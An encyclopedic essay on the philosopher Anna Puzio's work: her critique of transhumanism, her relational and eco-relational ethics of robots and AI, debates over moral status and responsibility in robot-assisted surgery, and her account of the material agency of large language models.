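# Anna Puzio's relational ethics of robots and AI

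## Background and the book on transhumanism, to 2023

Anna Puzio (born 1994) is a philosopher and Catholic theologian who works on the ethics of technology. She studied Catholic theology, philosophy and German studies in Münster and Munich, and completed a doctorate at the Munich School of Philosophy in 2021. After research posts in Germany and Vienna, she joined the Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) programme at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Older profiles, such as 4TU.Ethics' *Anna Puzio*, still list her at Twente. By 2026 she had moved to the University of Bern, where the Institut für Rechtsmedizin's *Dr. Anna Puzio* lists her as a postdoctoral researcher in forensic molecular biology who is still affiliated with ESDiT. She also advises the organisation AI and Faith, whose profile *Anna Puzio* gives Vienna as a second base and mentions the Network for Theology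 and AI, which she founded with colleagues.

### Moral status and the relational turn

Puzio's work on robots and AI is part of an older debate about moral status. A being has moral status if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs, at most, its owner. Many philosophers explain this difference by a property that the dog has and the car lacks, an explanation known as the properties approach.

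*A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) sets out the property-based approach to moral status in three steps: property P is sufficient for moral status S; entity E has property P; therefore entity E has moral status S. For Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975, the relevant property is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Other candidates are consciousness and rationality. Jeff Sebo applies the same reasoning to machines in *The Moral Circle* (2025), basing the moral status of AI systems on the capacity for sentience, or even a high probability of it.

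David Gunkel, who teaches at Northern Illinois University, and Mark Coeckelbergh, who teaches in Vienna, question each premise. They ask how we know that a given class of beings deserves a given status. Philosophers have no agreed definition of consciousness, so two people who both call it decisive may mean different things. They also ask how we know that a particular entity has the property. We infer another's pain from behaviour because we can't observe it directly, and engineers can build a machine that produces the same behaviour.

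These difficulties are serious, but they do not refute the properties approach. A being may well have a property that we define badly and detect poorly, and a doctor who treats a newborn for pain relies on a similarly uncertain inference. Sebo's appeal to probability in effect addresses the question about detection, because it does not require certainty. The properties approach still gives the least guidance in doubtful cases, which include robots.

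Gunkel and Coeckelbergh propose to reverse the order of reasoning, a move known as the relational turn. On their account, people meet an animal or a machine within a relationship, respond to it as a someone or a something, and then find properties that seem to justify the response. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's ethical claim comes before any knowledge of what that person is. Gunkel extends Levinas's "other" to robots. Coeckelbergh starts from language and technology. He argues that before anyone asks about the moral status of a pig, industrial farming and the usual ways of talking about livestock have already presented it as raw material for food. More recently, he has argued that declarations of moral status help to create the status they declare.

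Critics charge the view with relativism, because relationships differ from place to place. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that a status established in a society becomes a social fact, which no individual can change at will. But a slaveholding society also had stable social facts about who counted as a person, and calling them wrong requires a standard beyond those facts. Other critics, among them Henrik Skaug Sætra and Sven Nyholm, object that the view still relies on properties, since how we relate to a being depends on what it is like. The reply is that the view never excluded properties, but counts them as they appear to us within a relationship. (Puzio later named this position the as-if approach.) This fairly corrects Sætra but does not answer Nyholm, because the order of the steps by which people reach a moral response does not determine whether the response is correct. An ethics based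 on appearances would overlook an animal that suffers without showing it. Puzio is also a critic of the view, but her eco-relational approach of 2024 tries to take the relational idea further rather than retreat from it.

### The question of *Über-Menschen*

Lists of morally relevant properties have usually started from what human beings have. Puzio's dissertation, which came out in 2022, is a study of that starting point: what people take a human being to be, and what technology does to the idea. Puzio (2022), in *Über-Menschen*, plays on a double meaning. The German title can refer to superhumans or simply mean "about humans", and the thesis is that every design for a superhuman contains statements about ordinary ones. (The allusion is not to Nietzsche.)

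Her first illustration is the film hero Iron Man. Tony Stark tells the US Senate that he and his armour are one, so handing over the suit would mean handing over himself. Yet he is still called Stark throughout the films, and when another hero asks what he is without the armour, he lists several answers, beginning with "genius". Puzio uses these scenes to illustrate the book's central question of whether technology can be part of a person's body and identity.

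Puzio examines the designs of transhumanism, a movement that wants to transform human beings radically through technology. Her 2020 essay *Zwischen Ent- und Begrenzung*, which contains an early version of the argument, traces the movement's ideas to visionary essays by British and American scientists of the 1920s and 1930s. The movement took institutional form in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, which claimed about 6,000 followers in more than 100 countries. Transhumanists hope to extend healthy life by centuries or without limit. As a stopgap, some have their bodies frozen in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. They also want stronger minds, new senses and control over their moods. Many hope for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mental contents to a computer.

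Puzio distinguishes transhumanism from technological posthumanism, which critics often confuse with it. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings, while technological posthumanists want to move beyond the human species to an artificial successor. The distinction matters for her method because people with different goals may hold different views of what a human being is.

As a theologian, she also notices how much of the programme uses religious imagery of paradise, immortality and the end of suffering. Transhumanists mostly keep their distance from religion, however. In a 2006 survey of the World Transhumanist Association's members, which Puzio cites, 62 per cent called themselves secular or atheist and 24 per cent religious or spiritual. Pearce's position is typical of this mixture of religious imagery and distance from religion, since he holds that people will have to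 engineer paradise if they want it.

Research on transhumanism had concentrated on its most spectacular visions, above all uploading. Puzio instead works through the statements of six authors: Bostrom, Pearce, Natasha Vita-More, Max More, James Hughes and Aubrey de Grey. She tests their arguments from within rather than against an outside standard. She began with some sympathy. In *Featured Interview*, a conversation with David Brenner, she recalled hoping to find approaches there that contemporary anthropology could use, but reading the transhumanists ended that hope. (Anthropology in this German sense is philosophical reflection on what a human being is, and its branch, the anthropology of technology, studies how technology changes the answer.)

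### The human being as a stock of information

None of the six authors offers a worked-out theory of the human being, so Puzio reconstructs one from their arguments. She finds five recurring lines of thought, which she calls discourses, about human nature, the human being as a machine, the genes, the brain, and the relation of body and mind. She argues that each discourse reduces a complicated phenomenon to one component, which then looks easy to change. She summarizes the discourses in English in a later article, Puzio (2023), in *The Future of Humanity*.

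Genetics is her clearest case. Hughes, Bostrom and Pearce trace character, emotion, moral choice and even happiness to genes, which seems to imply that strengthening the good genes and removing the bad ones would produce a better human being with a better life. Puzio draws on the philosophy of biology to reply that genes do not contain instructions in the way a sentence contains a meaning. Their effects depend on the cell and the environment, and "gene" names a temporary functional unit more than a thing with a fixed place on the DNA. This counts heavily against the idea of a gene for kindness. But her conclusion that genes "cannot be 'rewritten', 'cut out' or transferred" is too strong. Laboratories do cut and rewrite stretches of DNA, and the same article lists the gene-editing method CRISPR among current techniques for altering bodies. She needs only the narrower claim, which her argument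 does support, that editing DNA gives no reliable control over traits that depend on many genes and on a person's life and environment.

Puzio borrows the word "cerebrocentrism" from the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs for the belief that a person is his or her brain. Fuchs describes three interlocking circles: one between brain and body, one that also includes the environment, and one between persons. He argues that perception, feeling and conscious experience arise only in their interplay. Puzio infers that mind uploading is implausible, since a brain cannot work in isolation. The inference is good against the idea that a mind could be extracted from the brain and stored on a disk. But a defender of uploading could answer that the computer would simulate a body and surroundings too, and Fuchs's circles do not show that a simulated body is not a body.

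Puzio finds a single idea underlying the five discourses, that of information. If thinking is information processing and consciousness is a program, then the body is only a carrier, and whatever runs on one carrier can run on another forever. This explains the ambivalence she observes throughout the literature, in which transhumanists give the body much attention but little regard. Vita-More calls it a "design object" and has drawn up a prototype of its successor, and de Grey compares it to a house or a car in need of remodelling.

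Puzio also asks what these authors count as an improvement. Pearce expects lasting happiness from drugs and brain stimulation, and hardly mentions how people live or with whom. The transhumanists prize intelligence, fitness, beauty and youth, and present old, sick and disabled bodies as defects. Puzio regards this as discrimination that the word "enhancement" conceals. Her evidence is uneven. She cites a passage in which Bostrom imagines people so short of money that they live as brains in tanks, and treats it as a sign of his economic way of thinking. But Bostrom presents that scenario as one possible outcome of competition in a machine economy, not as a goal, so it is weak evidence of transhumanist ideals. Pearce on happiness and Vita-More on the body are stronger evidence.

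Following Hannah Arendt's analysis of totalitarian ideology, Puzio argues that transhumanist reasoning is detached from experience, and she calls aspects of the movement "proto-totalitarian". She concludes that it can contribute nothing to a new anthropology except mistakes to avoid.

### Against a fixed human nature

The belief in a fixed human nature is the mistake that matters most for her later work. Puzio argues that transhumanists treat human nature as something that can be determined, find it deficient, and plan to replace it with a better one, but never say what human nature consists of.

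Puzio's charge that transhumanists treat human nature as fixed still holds if "fixed" means that this nature has a definite content at any given moment. Transhumanists insist that the species is unfinished. They appeal to Darwin, and More has called humanity a temporary stage on an evolutionary path. But a transhumanist can accept that human nature has a history and still suppose that an expert can identify its present content, evaluate it and improve it. The process ends in another nature, the posthuman one, so this account of change still relies on the idea of an essence.

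Puzio gives two reasons for abandoning the idea of human nature. No one has produced an agreed account of what it includes, and people use the phrase to push through conclusions they reached on other grounds. Opponents of a technology call it contrary to human nature, transhumanists call human nature defective and in need of the same technology, and neither side has to say what human nature is. The second reason is stronger. The first resembles Gunkel's complaint about consciousness and has the same limit, because disagreement about a definition does not show that there is nothing to define. One could also define human nature modestly, for example as the traits most humans currently share, without drawing any moral from it. Puzio's argument therefore counts against using human nature as a premise in ethics, but it has little bearing on how biologists use the term.

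### Wearables and the anthropology of technology

The last part of *Über-Menschen* turns from the transhumanists to ordinary life, and its best example also opens the book. A smartwatch measures the pulse, a tracker counts steps, an app tracks sleep and a phone wakes its user. These devices stay outside the skin and make nobody posthuman, but according to Puzio they are still changing our understanding of the body.

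Suppose a woman wakes up feeling rested, looks at her watch and finds a poor sleep score. On the information picture, her body is a carrier of data that the watch has read, and the only question is whether the reading is accurate. Puzio's account draws on Don Ihde, an American philosopher who studied the relations between people, their tools and the world, and who refused to treat technology as separate from everyday experience. On this view, the woman's use of the watch, not the device alone, has made it part of how she knows her own body, and tomorrow she may look at the score before she asks herself how she feels.

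A daily step goal also reflects somebody's idea of a sufficiently active person. Transhumanists defend "morphological freedom", the right of individuals to alter the bodies they own, and would see the woman as a free agent managing her property. Puzio answers that the woman chose the watch but not the ideal. Social norms about fitness and beauty influence her through her own decisions, which makes it hard to tell self-determination from determination by others. Still, Puzio does not regard technology on or in the body as an invasion. It can also widen a person's sense of what a body may be, as a prosthesis or a cochlear implant does.

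For a general view of such mixtures, Puzio turns to Donna Haraway, the American theorist who brought the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, into feminist thought. Haraway's cyborg represents the failure of neat divisions between human and animal, human and machine, man and woman, and nature and culture, rather than an upgraded superhuman. Haraway belongs to critical posthumanism, which, despite its name, is about overcoming an inherited concept of the human, not superseding the species. Puzio takes from it the ideas that all knowledge of human beings comes from some historical and cultural position, and that humans have a kind of kinship with animals and machines. She deliberately doesn't build a system from these ideas, because a finished theory of the human being would repeat the error she has just criticised.

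### What the reviewers made of it

Grunwald (2023), in *Anna Puzio. Über-Menschen*, welcomed Puzio's book as a systematic contribution to the debate on transhumanism and its anthropological premises. Fabricius (2023) reviewed the book at length in *›Superhappiness‹, ›Superintelligenz‹ und ›nichts weiter als ein Haufen Neuronen und Synapsen‹*, published in *Ethik und Gesellschaft*. He called it overdue on the German market and useful as a reference work, and endorsed the suspicion that transhumanism is ideological.

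One of Fabricius's two reservations concerns the cyborg. Puzio writes that human life is full of hybrids, and Fabricius cannot tell whether this means we are all cyborgs already. The complaint is justified. A smartwatch probably changes how its wearer experiences her body, but the much stronger claim that the watch is part of her body does not follow. If "cyborg" covers both the watch's wearer and the artist Neil Harbisson, who hears colours through an antenna implanted in his head, the word no longer marks a difference that an ethicist might need, for instance in deciding whether taking a device away is theft or injury.

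Fabricius's other reservation is that the relation between anthropology and ethics still needs working out. A phenomenologist would raise an objection that strengthens this reservation. German philosophers of the body, Fuchs among them, distinguish the *Leib*, the body as a person lives and feels it, from the *Körper*, the body as a thing that others can weigh and repair. Puzio often cites these philosophers, but she rejects the distinction as dualistic and speaks only of the *Körper*. The phenomenologist would object that she has then conceded the main point to her opponents, because if the body is simply a *Körper*, it can function well or badly, and nobody owes a thing respect for functioning.

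In this form the objection rules out too much. Puzio does not think of the body as a mere mechanism. One of her main complaints is that transhumanists cannot account for felt experience or for the unity of body and mind, so she relies on the lived body even where she avoids the term. She is also mistaken about the dualism, because one body can be given in two ways, from inside and from outside, without being two substances. Her own example depends on this distinction. The woman who feels rested but reads that she is not is aware of her body in both ways at once, and an account of wearables should be able to describe the disagreement between them.

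The part about respect is harder to answer. Those who believe in a fixed human nature can easily explain why sick or disabled people have the same claim on us as anyone else: they share that nature. Puzio wants to protect these people from the transhumanists' grading of bodies, but she has given up that explanation. Haraway's idea of kinship gives her an inclusive picture of how beings are connected. That connection does not by itself establish what they owe one another, and *Über-Menschen* largely leaves open how such obligations would follow from it.

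### The entangled human being

Puzio developed the constructive half of the book further in a later article, *The entangled human being*, which takes a new materialist approach to the anthropology of technology. New materialism is a family of theories, including those of Haraway and the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, according to which things take shape through their relations and matter has a form of agency. The last chapters of *Über-Menschen* already draw on both thinkers, but in the article Puzio names her whole approach after new materialism.

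Barad denies that the partners in a relation exist as finished items before it, and coined the word "intra-action" to avoid suggesting that they do. In everyday thinking, by contrast, the person and the smartwatch exist first, and then the person puts the watch on. On Barad's view, "a person who slept badly" and "a device that measures sleep" come about together, in a practice that also includes sensors, a company's scoring method and a culture that cares about rest. Matter has agency here in the thin sense that what the sensor can and cannot register affects the result. This doesn't require the sensor to intend anything.

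This view helps Puzio with the question the book left open. It gives her a reason, beyond the lack of an agreed definition, for refusing to say what a human being is apart from animals, tools and surroundings, because on this view no such separate being exists. But if everything takes shape through relations, then so do landmines and landfill sites, and entanglement alone cannot determine which relations deserve protection. *Philosophical Anthropology of Technology* describes her research project at Twente, which compared humans, animals and machines. The project brought her to the debate about robots by asking whether we can attribute consciousness, agency, autonomy and intelligence to technology as well.

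## The eco-relational approach and its critics, 2024

Puzio came to think that the usual question, whether a robot can be conscious, autonomous or an agent, is badly put. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, argues that philosophers of robotics start with a finished human and a finished robot and only then ask what tie could form between them. They have written a good deal about friendship and love with robots, and some people do become attached to them. When spare parts for the robot dog AIBO ran out, owners held funerals for their broken machines. But Puzio thinks the ties begin earlier, in the capacities and actions that philosophers use to define autonomy, agency and responsibility.

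Puzio calls her alternative "eco-relational", from the Greek *oikos*, house. The house includes animals and machines as well as people. She prefers the word to "environment", which puts humans in the middle and everything else around them. The term goes back to the philosopher Glen Mazis, and she also takes many of her examples from his 2008 book on humans, animals and machines.

### Two approaches that begin with human beings

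Puzio repeats Gunkel's doubts about defining and detecting consciousness and adds two objections of her own to the properties approach. First, the proposed properties compete with each other. Kenneth Einar Himma bases moral agency and responsibility on consciousness, Robert Sparrow bases moral status on the capacity to suffer, and others prefer cognitive abilities. Second, she argues that any list of human attributes discriminates against people who do not show them. If the criterion is reasoning, a newborn and a man with advanced dementia both fail to meet it. A looser criterion, such as having a body or being mortal, includes them but no longer separates humans from other animals.

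These philosophers disagree less than they seem to, because some of them are answering different questions. Himma asks who can be blamed and Sparrow asks who can be wronged, and a baby can be wronged before it can be blamed. Whether the charge of exclusion holds depends on how a philosopher uses the property. In the three-step form that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh give the approach, the property is sufficient for moral status, so a being without it may still qualify in some other way. The charge does hold against anyone who makes a demanding property necessary. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), a chapter that defends the properties approach against the relational one, stresses rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness, so the risk of exclusion is real. Sentience carries much less of this risk, because newborns and people with dementia can feel pain.

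Puzio objects to the as-if approach on the grounds that ethics should not depend on how a being appears to someone. The same robot may look like a companion to one nurse and like equipment to another. People have a concept of dignity partly to protect those whom others fail to value. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) adds that developers design social AI to evoke moral responses, so we need some further basis for distinguishing relationships that deserve those responses from those that don't.

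Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer Puzio by name, along with other critics who accuse them of relativism. They call themselves pluralists, arguing that societies share norms but interpret them differently, and that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. Like their argument from social facts, this reply does not help people whom the cooperating parties have left out, and Puzio's appeal to dignity is about those people. But the appeal also creates a problem for Puzio, because dignity that holds regardless of relationships is hard to explain in a relational ethics.

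Puzio's other objection to the as-if approach gives the article its title. Someone who treats a robot as if it had feelings models those feelings on human ones, so the properties stay human-centred. The approach also still treats the relationship as an interaction between two separate individuals, whereas Puzio wants to show that they were never quite separate.

### Capacities that need a body and a world

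Puzio's positive argument starts with birds. Many birds return to feeding spots and nesting sites using what researchers call mental maps. The bird relies on what Mazis calls a "felt understanding", which it has through its body's sense of its surroundings, rather than on a picture in its head. Puzio concludes that birds have their own kind of intelligence, knowledge and memory, and that nobody can describe these abilities without describing the body and the landscape in which the bird uses them. Cormorants notice when they get a different number of fish than usual, and starlings recognise patterns of syntax. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarks that it would be silly to call a dolphin unintelligent because it can't operate a computer.

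Puzio applies the lesson to machines. If we define intelligence or autonomy by the human case and then test a robot for it, we know the result before we begin. This is a fair complaint about much of robot ethics, but one can accept it and still rely on properties, as long as they are described better.

She goes further, saying that nobody possesses intelligence, emotions or consciousness. We enact them, and verbs such as knowing and feeling describe them better than nouns do. She draws on Martin Heidegger, for whom human existence is always already involved in a world, and on Fuchs's idea of body memory, the kind of knowledge a pianist has in her hands. But in the ordinary sense of "can", a sleeping pianist can still play the piano, and a patient under anaesthetic is still a being who reasons. We often need this ordinary sense in ethics, because we owe people a good deal even when they are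 enacting very little. Puzio could say that body memory persists through sleep, but then it would be something the sleeper possesses.

The last step in the argument is that human abilities involve other beings. Emotions respond to something outside the person, and what we now count as human intelligence relies on computers. Puzio, following Mazis, calls such abilities "co-accomplishments". A hearing aid both extends and changes what its wearer perceives. A person with locked-in syndrome can learn to switch on a light through a brain-computer interface, but only after the person and the device have adapted to each other.

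Puzio derives from such cases the idea of hybrid action, which a human and a machine produce together and which is more than the sum of their contributions. The term draws on the work of the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. In his best-known example, an ultrasound scan presents the fetus as a patient and gives the parents a decision to make about abortion, though it does not make that decision itself. Verbeek infers that moral agency arises only in relations between people and things. F. Allan Hanson, whom Puzio also discusses, speaks of "joint responsibility" but still gives the human will a special status. Puzio is closer to Verbeek. She calls the machine's share non-human agency, which, like Barad's agency of matter, requires no intentions.

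### Who operates, and who answers for a mistake

Puzio's main example of hybrid action is surgery with robots such as the da Vinci system. The surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments inside the patient's body. The robot provides a better view and more precise movements, changes how the team communicates, and lets surgeons attempt interventions they could not perform without it. Because surgeon and robot adjust to each other, Puzio regards the operation as a new kind of action rather than the old one with a machine added.

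She also writes that the robot responds to the surgeon's verbal and non-verbal cues and suggests other approaches or breaks. This describes da Vinci poorly, because the surgeon controls its every movement from the console, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, which also reports that 86 per cent of the surgical robots cleared by US regulators work at this lowest level of autonomy. Her example still works without this claim. Even a robot that takes no initiative scales the surgeon's movements and filters out tremor, as *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* explains, so the cut differs from the one the surgeon's hand would have made.

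More independent machines are also already in use. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) cite lasers that reshape the cornea and robots that mill bone for an implant, both of which carry out a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises. Learning systems are further from clinical use. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that researchers have had a robot complete a complex procedure on experimental tissue, but surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

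Puzio's example of a da Vinci operation does not include an error, but the three approaches would differ in how they handled one, such as an instrument tearing an artery.

According to the properties approach, an agent needs something like consciousness or intentions. The surgeon has them and the robot doesn't, so the surgeon operated, using the robot as a complicated instrument, and the robot is never responsible for anything. The surgeon is responsible for the tear if she was careless, the people who built the robot are responsible if a software fault moved the arm, and the hospital is responsible if it skipped the maintenance.

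On the as-if approach, the verdict depends largely on how the robot appears to the team. A console robot looks like equipment, so the verdict is probably the same. A later system that talks, gives warnings and takes over the suturing may seem like a colleague, and the nurses may start to say that the robot made the mistake. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh developed their approach mainly to address how we should treat robots, and Puzio notes that Coeckelbergh explicitly left the concept of moral agency unchanged. Extending the approach to blame would be awkward, because a manufacturer could then draw blame away from itself by giving the robot a friendlier voice.

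If an artery is torn during robot-assisted surgery, the eco-relational approach implies that the surgeon, robot and team tore it together, because they performed the operation together. Puzio doesn't say who is responsible. She mentions the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contribute, and asks how a being that exists only in relations can still be an accountable subject. But something can shape what a surgeon does without sharing the blame, as the lamp above the operating table does. Puzio's view does help the investigation, because it directs attention to how the robot changed what the surgeon could see and feel, and how far the surgeon's training led her to rely on it, before anyone decides whether she was careless.

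One can divide responsibility without the concept of hybrid action, however. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association's new liability framework for clinical AI divides it among physicians, developers and health systems. According to Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, the association holds that the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm should be accountable. Tanner also describes the case that is hardest for the individualist view, in which software agents act on their own and clinicians may not know why. In most US states liability still lies with the health care provider. The remedy under discussion, even for this case, is to have technology companies bear part of it, and nobody involved proposes to hold the machine, or the surgeon and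 machine as a pair, responsible.

### The test of pain

*Not Relational Enough?* is mainly about agency, autonomy and responsibility, and it contains no test for which robots, if any, have moral status. Other relational accounts go further. *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity* (Liu and Wang, 2026), for example, proposes a basis for that status. Puzio grants that ethics cannot rest on relationships alone, because how we treat a being cannot depend only on our subjective relationship with it.

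Still, her argument affects moral status. She writes that if every capacity depends on a body, on surroundings and on other beings, it becomes doubtful whether properties can be a basis for ethical concepts at all. Pain is a good test of this inference because it is the property that most defenders of animals rely on.

A dog's pain from a broken leg depends on nerves and tissue, on what the dog was doing when it fell, and perhaps on whether a familiar person is sitting beside it. Everything Puzio says about capacities is true of this pain, but none of it suggests that the pain is unimportant or that something else is the reason to call a vet. Her premise explains how the pain comes about, while the properties approach makes a claim about why it matters, so the two are compatible.

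If pain takes different forms in different bodies, a researcher who looks for a human grimace will miss pain in a fish. Puzio's advice to study each being in its own body and surroundings would improve the search, but the search would still be for a property that matters.

Puzio has another reply available. She asks, with the robot researcher Kate Darling, whether we really care about such properties in everyday life, given that we rarely check for consciousness before we respond to someone. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh argue similarly about animals, replacing Jeremy Bentham's question of whether they can suffer with a focus on the concrete encounter between a person and an animal. Though we rarely check, we do change our behaviour when we find out that we were wrong, as a farmer might after learning that a routine procedure hurts the calves.

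The difficulty is greater with robots. An engineer can give a robot arm sensors that register damage and a program that pulls the arm back. If a property is something a being enacts in its own way, then the arm enacts pain, but most people would want to know whether it feels anything. Puzio's examples do not help answer that question, because nearly all of them are cognitive: maps, counting, syntax and calculation. It is plausible that a being that does these things differently is still intelligent, but a being could do everything that goes with pain and feel nothing.

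### Jecker on identity and law

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker was the first to reply in print. She likes much of the article but thinks that Puzio's view turns human identity into "a jumble", because if humans and non-humans partly make each other what they are, no purely human being is left. In *Towards an Eco-Relational Approach*, Puzio (2024) accepts this conclusion but does not see it as a problem. She answers that there never was a "pure human", for the same reason that there is no fixed human nature. Other people raise us, and we need bacteria, insects and plants to stay alive. She adds that she does not want to erase every difference, since each kind of being keeps its "own way of being".

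The reply partly succeeds. We can tell a nurse from a care robot, and ask whether the robot is a poor substitute, without assuming that humans are pure, so the jumble is less alarming than it sounds. But Puzio's examples of things we need to survive show only that humans depend on other beings. They don't establish the stronger claim that non-humans help to constitute us, since we can depend on something that isn't part of who we are, as a sailor depends on the wind.

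Jecker's other challenge is a counterexample. Philosophers use the term pre-reflective self-consciousness for the awareness, present in any experience before one thinks about it, that the experience is one's own. Jecker suggests that this property may be basic to persons and may not be relational. Puzio calls the idea problematic. She argues that humans have lived in relation to others from the beginning, so it is speculative to assume a consciousness that emerges independently of them. Her reply is about the origins of consciousness, while Jecker's point is about a feature of experience. Other people may have helped cause a woman's toothache, but she is still the only one who has it. Puzio does not discuss this feature, which leaves the objection unanswered, and it is the objection that matters most for the case of pain.

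They disagree, finally, about practice. Jecker suggests that we might accept Puzio's account of persons as metaphysics and keep it apart from applied ethics and law, where we go on holding individuals accountable. Puzio wants no such gap. She answers with a survey of legal scholars who have already loosened the division of the world into persons and things:

- Visa Kurki argues that the law's treatment of animals is more layered than that division allows. Eva Bernet Kempers and Margot Michel see a third category for animals emerging.
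- Tomasz Pietrzykowski proposes "non-personal subjects of law" for non-humans.
- Diana Mocanu suggests a partial legal capacity for AI systems, and Robert van den Hoven van Genderen thinks that AI could achieve legal personhood under certain conditions.
- Kamil Mamak wants criminal law to protect people's relationships with robots.

These proposals show that lawyers can work with more than two categories, but most don't show that lawyers need a relational account of persons. In a footnote Puzio concedes that most remain anthropocentric and that many attribute characteristics such as sentience or intelligence, which makes them versions of the properties approach. A legislature can also give an AI system partial capacity for purely practical reasons, just as legislatures have long let companies own property and sue without settling what a company is. That is close to the separation Jecker recommends.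 Mamak's proposal is the nearest to Puzio's own view because it protects a relationship. None of the proposals explains how a court should judge one surgeon's carelessness if her action was never wholly hers, and on this point Jecker still has no answer.

Puzio is more persuasive about design. She cites Christopher Frauenberger, a researcher in human-computer interaction, who argues that technology designers are really designing "configurations" of people and things and should ask which relations are meaningful. Designers can follow this advice without settling who is to blame when something goes wrong.

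### Gellers on systems, sources and ecology

Joshua Gellers of the University of North Florida, who has defended a relational view that includes both animals and machines, objects from the opposite side. In *Not Ecological Enough*, published in April 2024, Gellers credits Puzio with a better understanding of how morally significant properties work in experience. But he argues that she should start from ethical systems rather than ethical concepts, that she misdescribes earlier relational work, and that her approach is not ecological enough.

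Gellers uses "systems" to mean theories such as deep ecology, care ethics or new materialism. Puzio (2024), in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, replies that she wanted to criticise robot ethics from within, and that each of these theories would have imposed its own assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of her method, but it also explains a gap in the result. Someone who starts from care ethics has at least a rough idea of which relationships are worth having, namely those in which people meet each other's needs. Puzio says that we are related to everything in the house, but her reply to Gellers still leaves which relationships are morally valuable as a question to be investigated. Answering it would require an ethical system or some substitute for one.

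On the earlier literature, part of the quarrel is about citations, such as Mary Anne Warren's critique of the properties approach. The more interesting part concerns Coeckelbergh's phrase "properties-as-they-appear-to-us". Gellers reads the "us" as including the non-human world. Puzio finds the idea interesting but vague, and wonders how it would work. Coeckelbergh's article of 2010 gives each of them some support. In the part of it headed *Towards a social-relational approach*, he writes of features as we experience them in our consciousness, which sounds like a human "us". Barrow, in *Thinking unwise*, makes the same complaint about Gunkel, whose case-by-case judgements are necessarily human ones. (So are Puzio's, for that matter.)

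But Coeckelbergh also describes humans and robots as "relational entities" whose identity depends on their relations with others, and says that living with intelligent robots would change who we are. He sketches a "social ecology" of human and non-human beings that adapt to one another. Puzio's charge that the as-if approach includes only separate individuals is therefore unfair to this text. The difference is that Puzio develops the idea further. Coeckelbergh admits that his relational ontology needs more work, and Puzio does some of that work by examining relations in perception, memory and action.

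Puzio accepts the ecological criticism more readily than the others. Gellers wants machines to be included in the moral universe because of their place in the larger environment and their importance to it. He and Hoły-Łuczaj have since examined such a case in *Consider the Xenobot*, where they try to reconcile environmental philosophers, who deny moral concern to machines because they are neither alive nor natural, with philosophers of technology, who have been more willing to extend it. Puzio agrees that robot ethics should be ecologically sound as well as eco-relational, but admits that this is easier to demand than to develop.

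The owner of a robot dog may love it, and the dog's battery contains metals that someone had to mine, perhaps beside a river on which a village depends. Owner, dog, mine, river and village are all related. Puzio asks whether her approach can justify special protection for any of these relations, but leaves the question to later research.

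## Language models, personhood and the moral hierarchy, 2025 to 2026

In *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, Puzio (2025) extends her approach from robots to AI in general. She argues that a large language model, the kind of program that writes the answers of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, is material, even though it can seem, unlike a robot dog, to consist only of words. She thinks the debate about whether language models can be agents relies too heavily on the properties approach, because it considers a model in isolation. She looks for agency in a network instead, drawing on new materialism and actor-network theory.

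### A chatbot answer and its network

The sociologists Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed actor-network theory in the 1980s. They use "actor" for anything that affects what happens, intentionally or not. One of Latour's examples is a hotel manager whose guests keep leaving with their room keys. Asking them to leave the keys at the desk achieves little, and a written notice only slightly more, so the manager attaches a heavy metal weight to each key. Most guests now hand in the key to get the weight out of their pockets. A description of the people alone could not explain this change. Researchers using the theory are therefore meant to describe human and non-human contributions in the same terms, without deciding beforehand which of them matter.

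Puzio distinguishes several ways in which a language model is material. People and machines produce it under particular conditions, it takes concrete form in our devices, and it affects us and our bodies.

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks the chatbot on his phone whether he can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. The phone sends his question to a data centre, where chips that use electricity and need cooling calculate a reply piece by piece. The model was trained on text that doctors, journalists and forum users wrote for other purposes. Paid workers then compared sample answers, and if they preferred short and friendly ones, the model's answers became shorter and friendlier. Managers at the company decided how cautious it should be about medicine. The reply says that a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most adults, but it doesn't mention that ibuprofen can harm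 the kidneys when combined with some blood pressure drugs. The man takes the pills, and his kidneys may be damaged because the warning was missing.

In Puzio's terms, the network behind a chatbot's reply includes human workers, large technology companies, and environmental and technological non-humans. Considering this network is useful because an ethicist who asks only whether the chatbot understood the question will miss which replies the company told its workers to prefer. Actor-network theory isn't necessary for this, since journalists have investigated the pay of data workers and the water use of data centres without attributing agency to non-humans. Puzio's framework adds a way to consider these matters together, along with the effects on the user's body, which reports on labour or energy tend to omit.

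### Digital twins and sex robots

Puzio also examines effects on bodies in *Digital twins for trans people in healthcare* (2025), written with Jose Luis Guerrero Quiñones. A digital twin is an AI-powered model of a patient's body that updates in real time. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, the twin produces a specific body as well as representing one, and so influences a trans patient's gender identity and self-understanding. Haemoglobin illustrates how this could happen. A trans man on testosterone usually has a level in the male range. If a twin relied on the sex in his old records, it might flag that level as too high. His doctor might then lower the dose, and his body would change to fit the model. This makes the causal claim plausible. But the twin would have misled the doctor only if it had misrepresented the patient's body, so the idea that twins produce bodies cannot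 replace the idea that they represent them. In a follow-up, Puzio and Guerrero Quiñones propose a framework for developing and using such twins.

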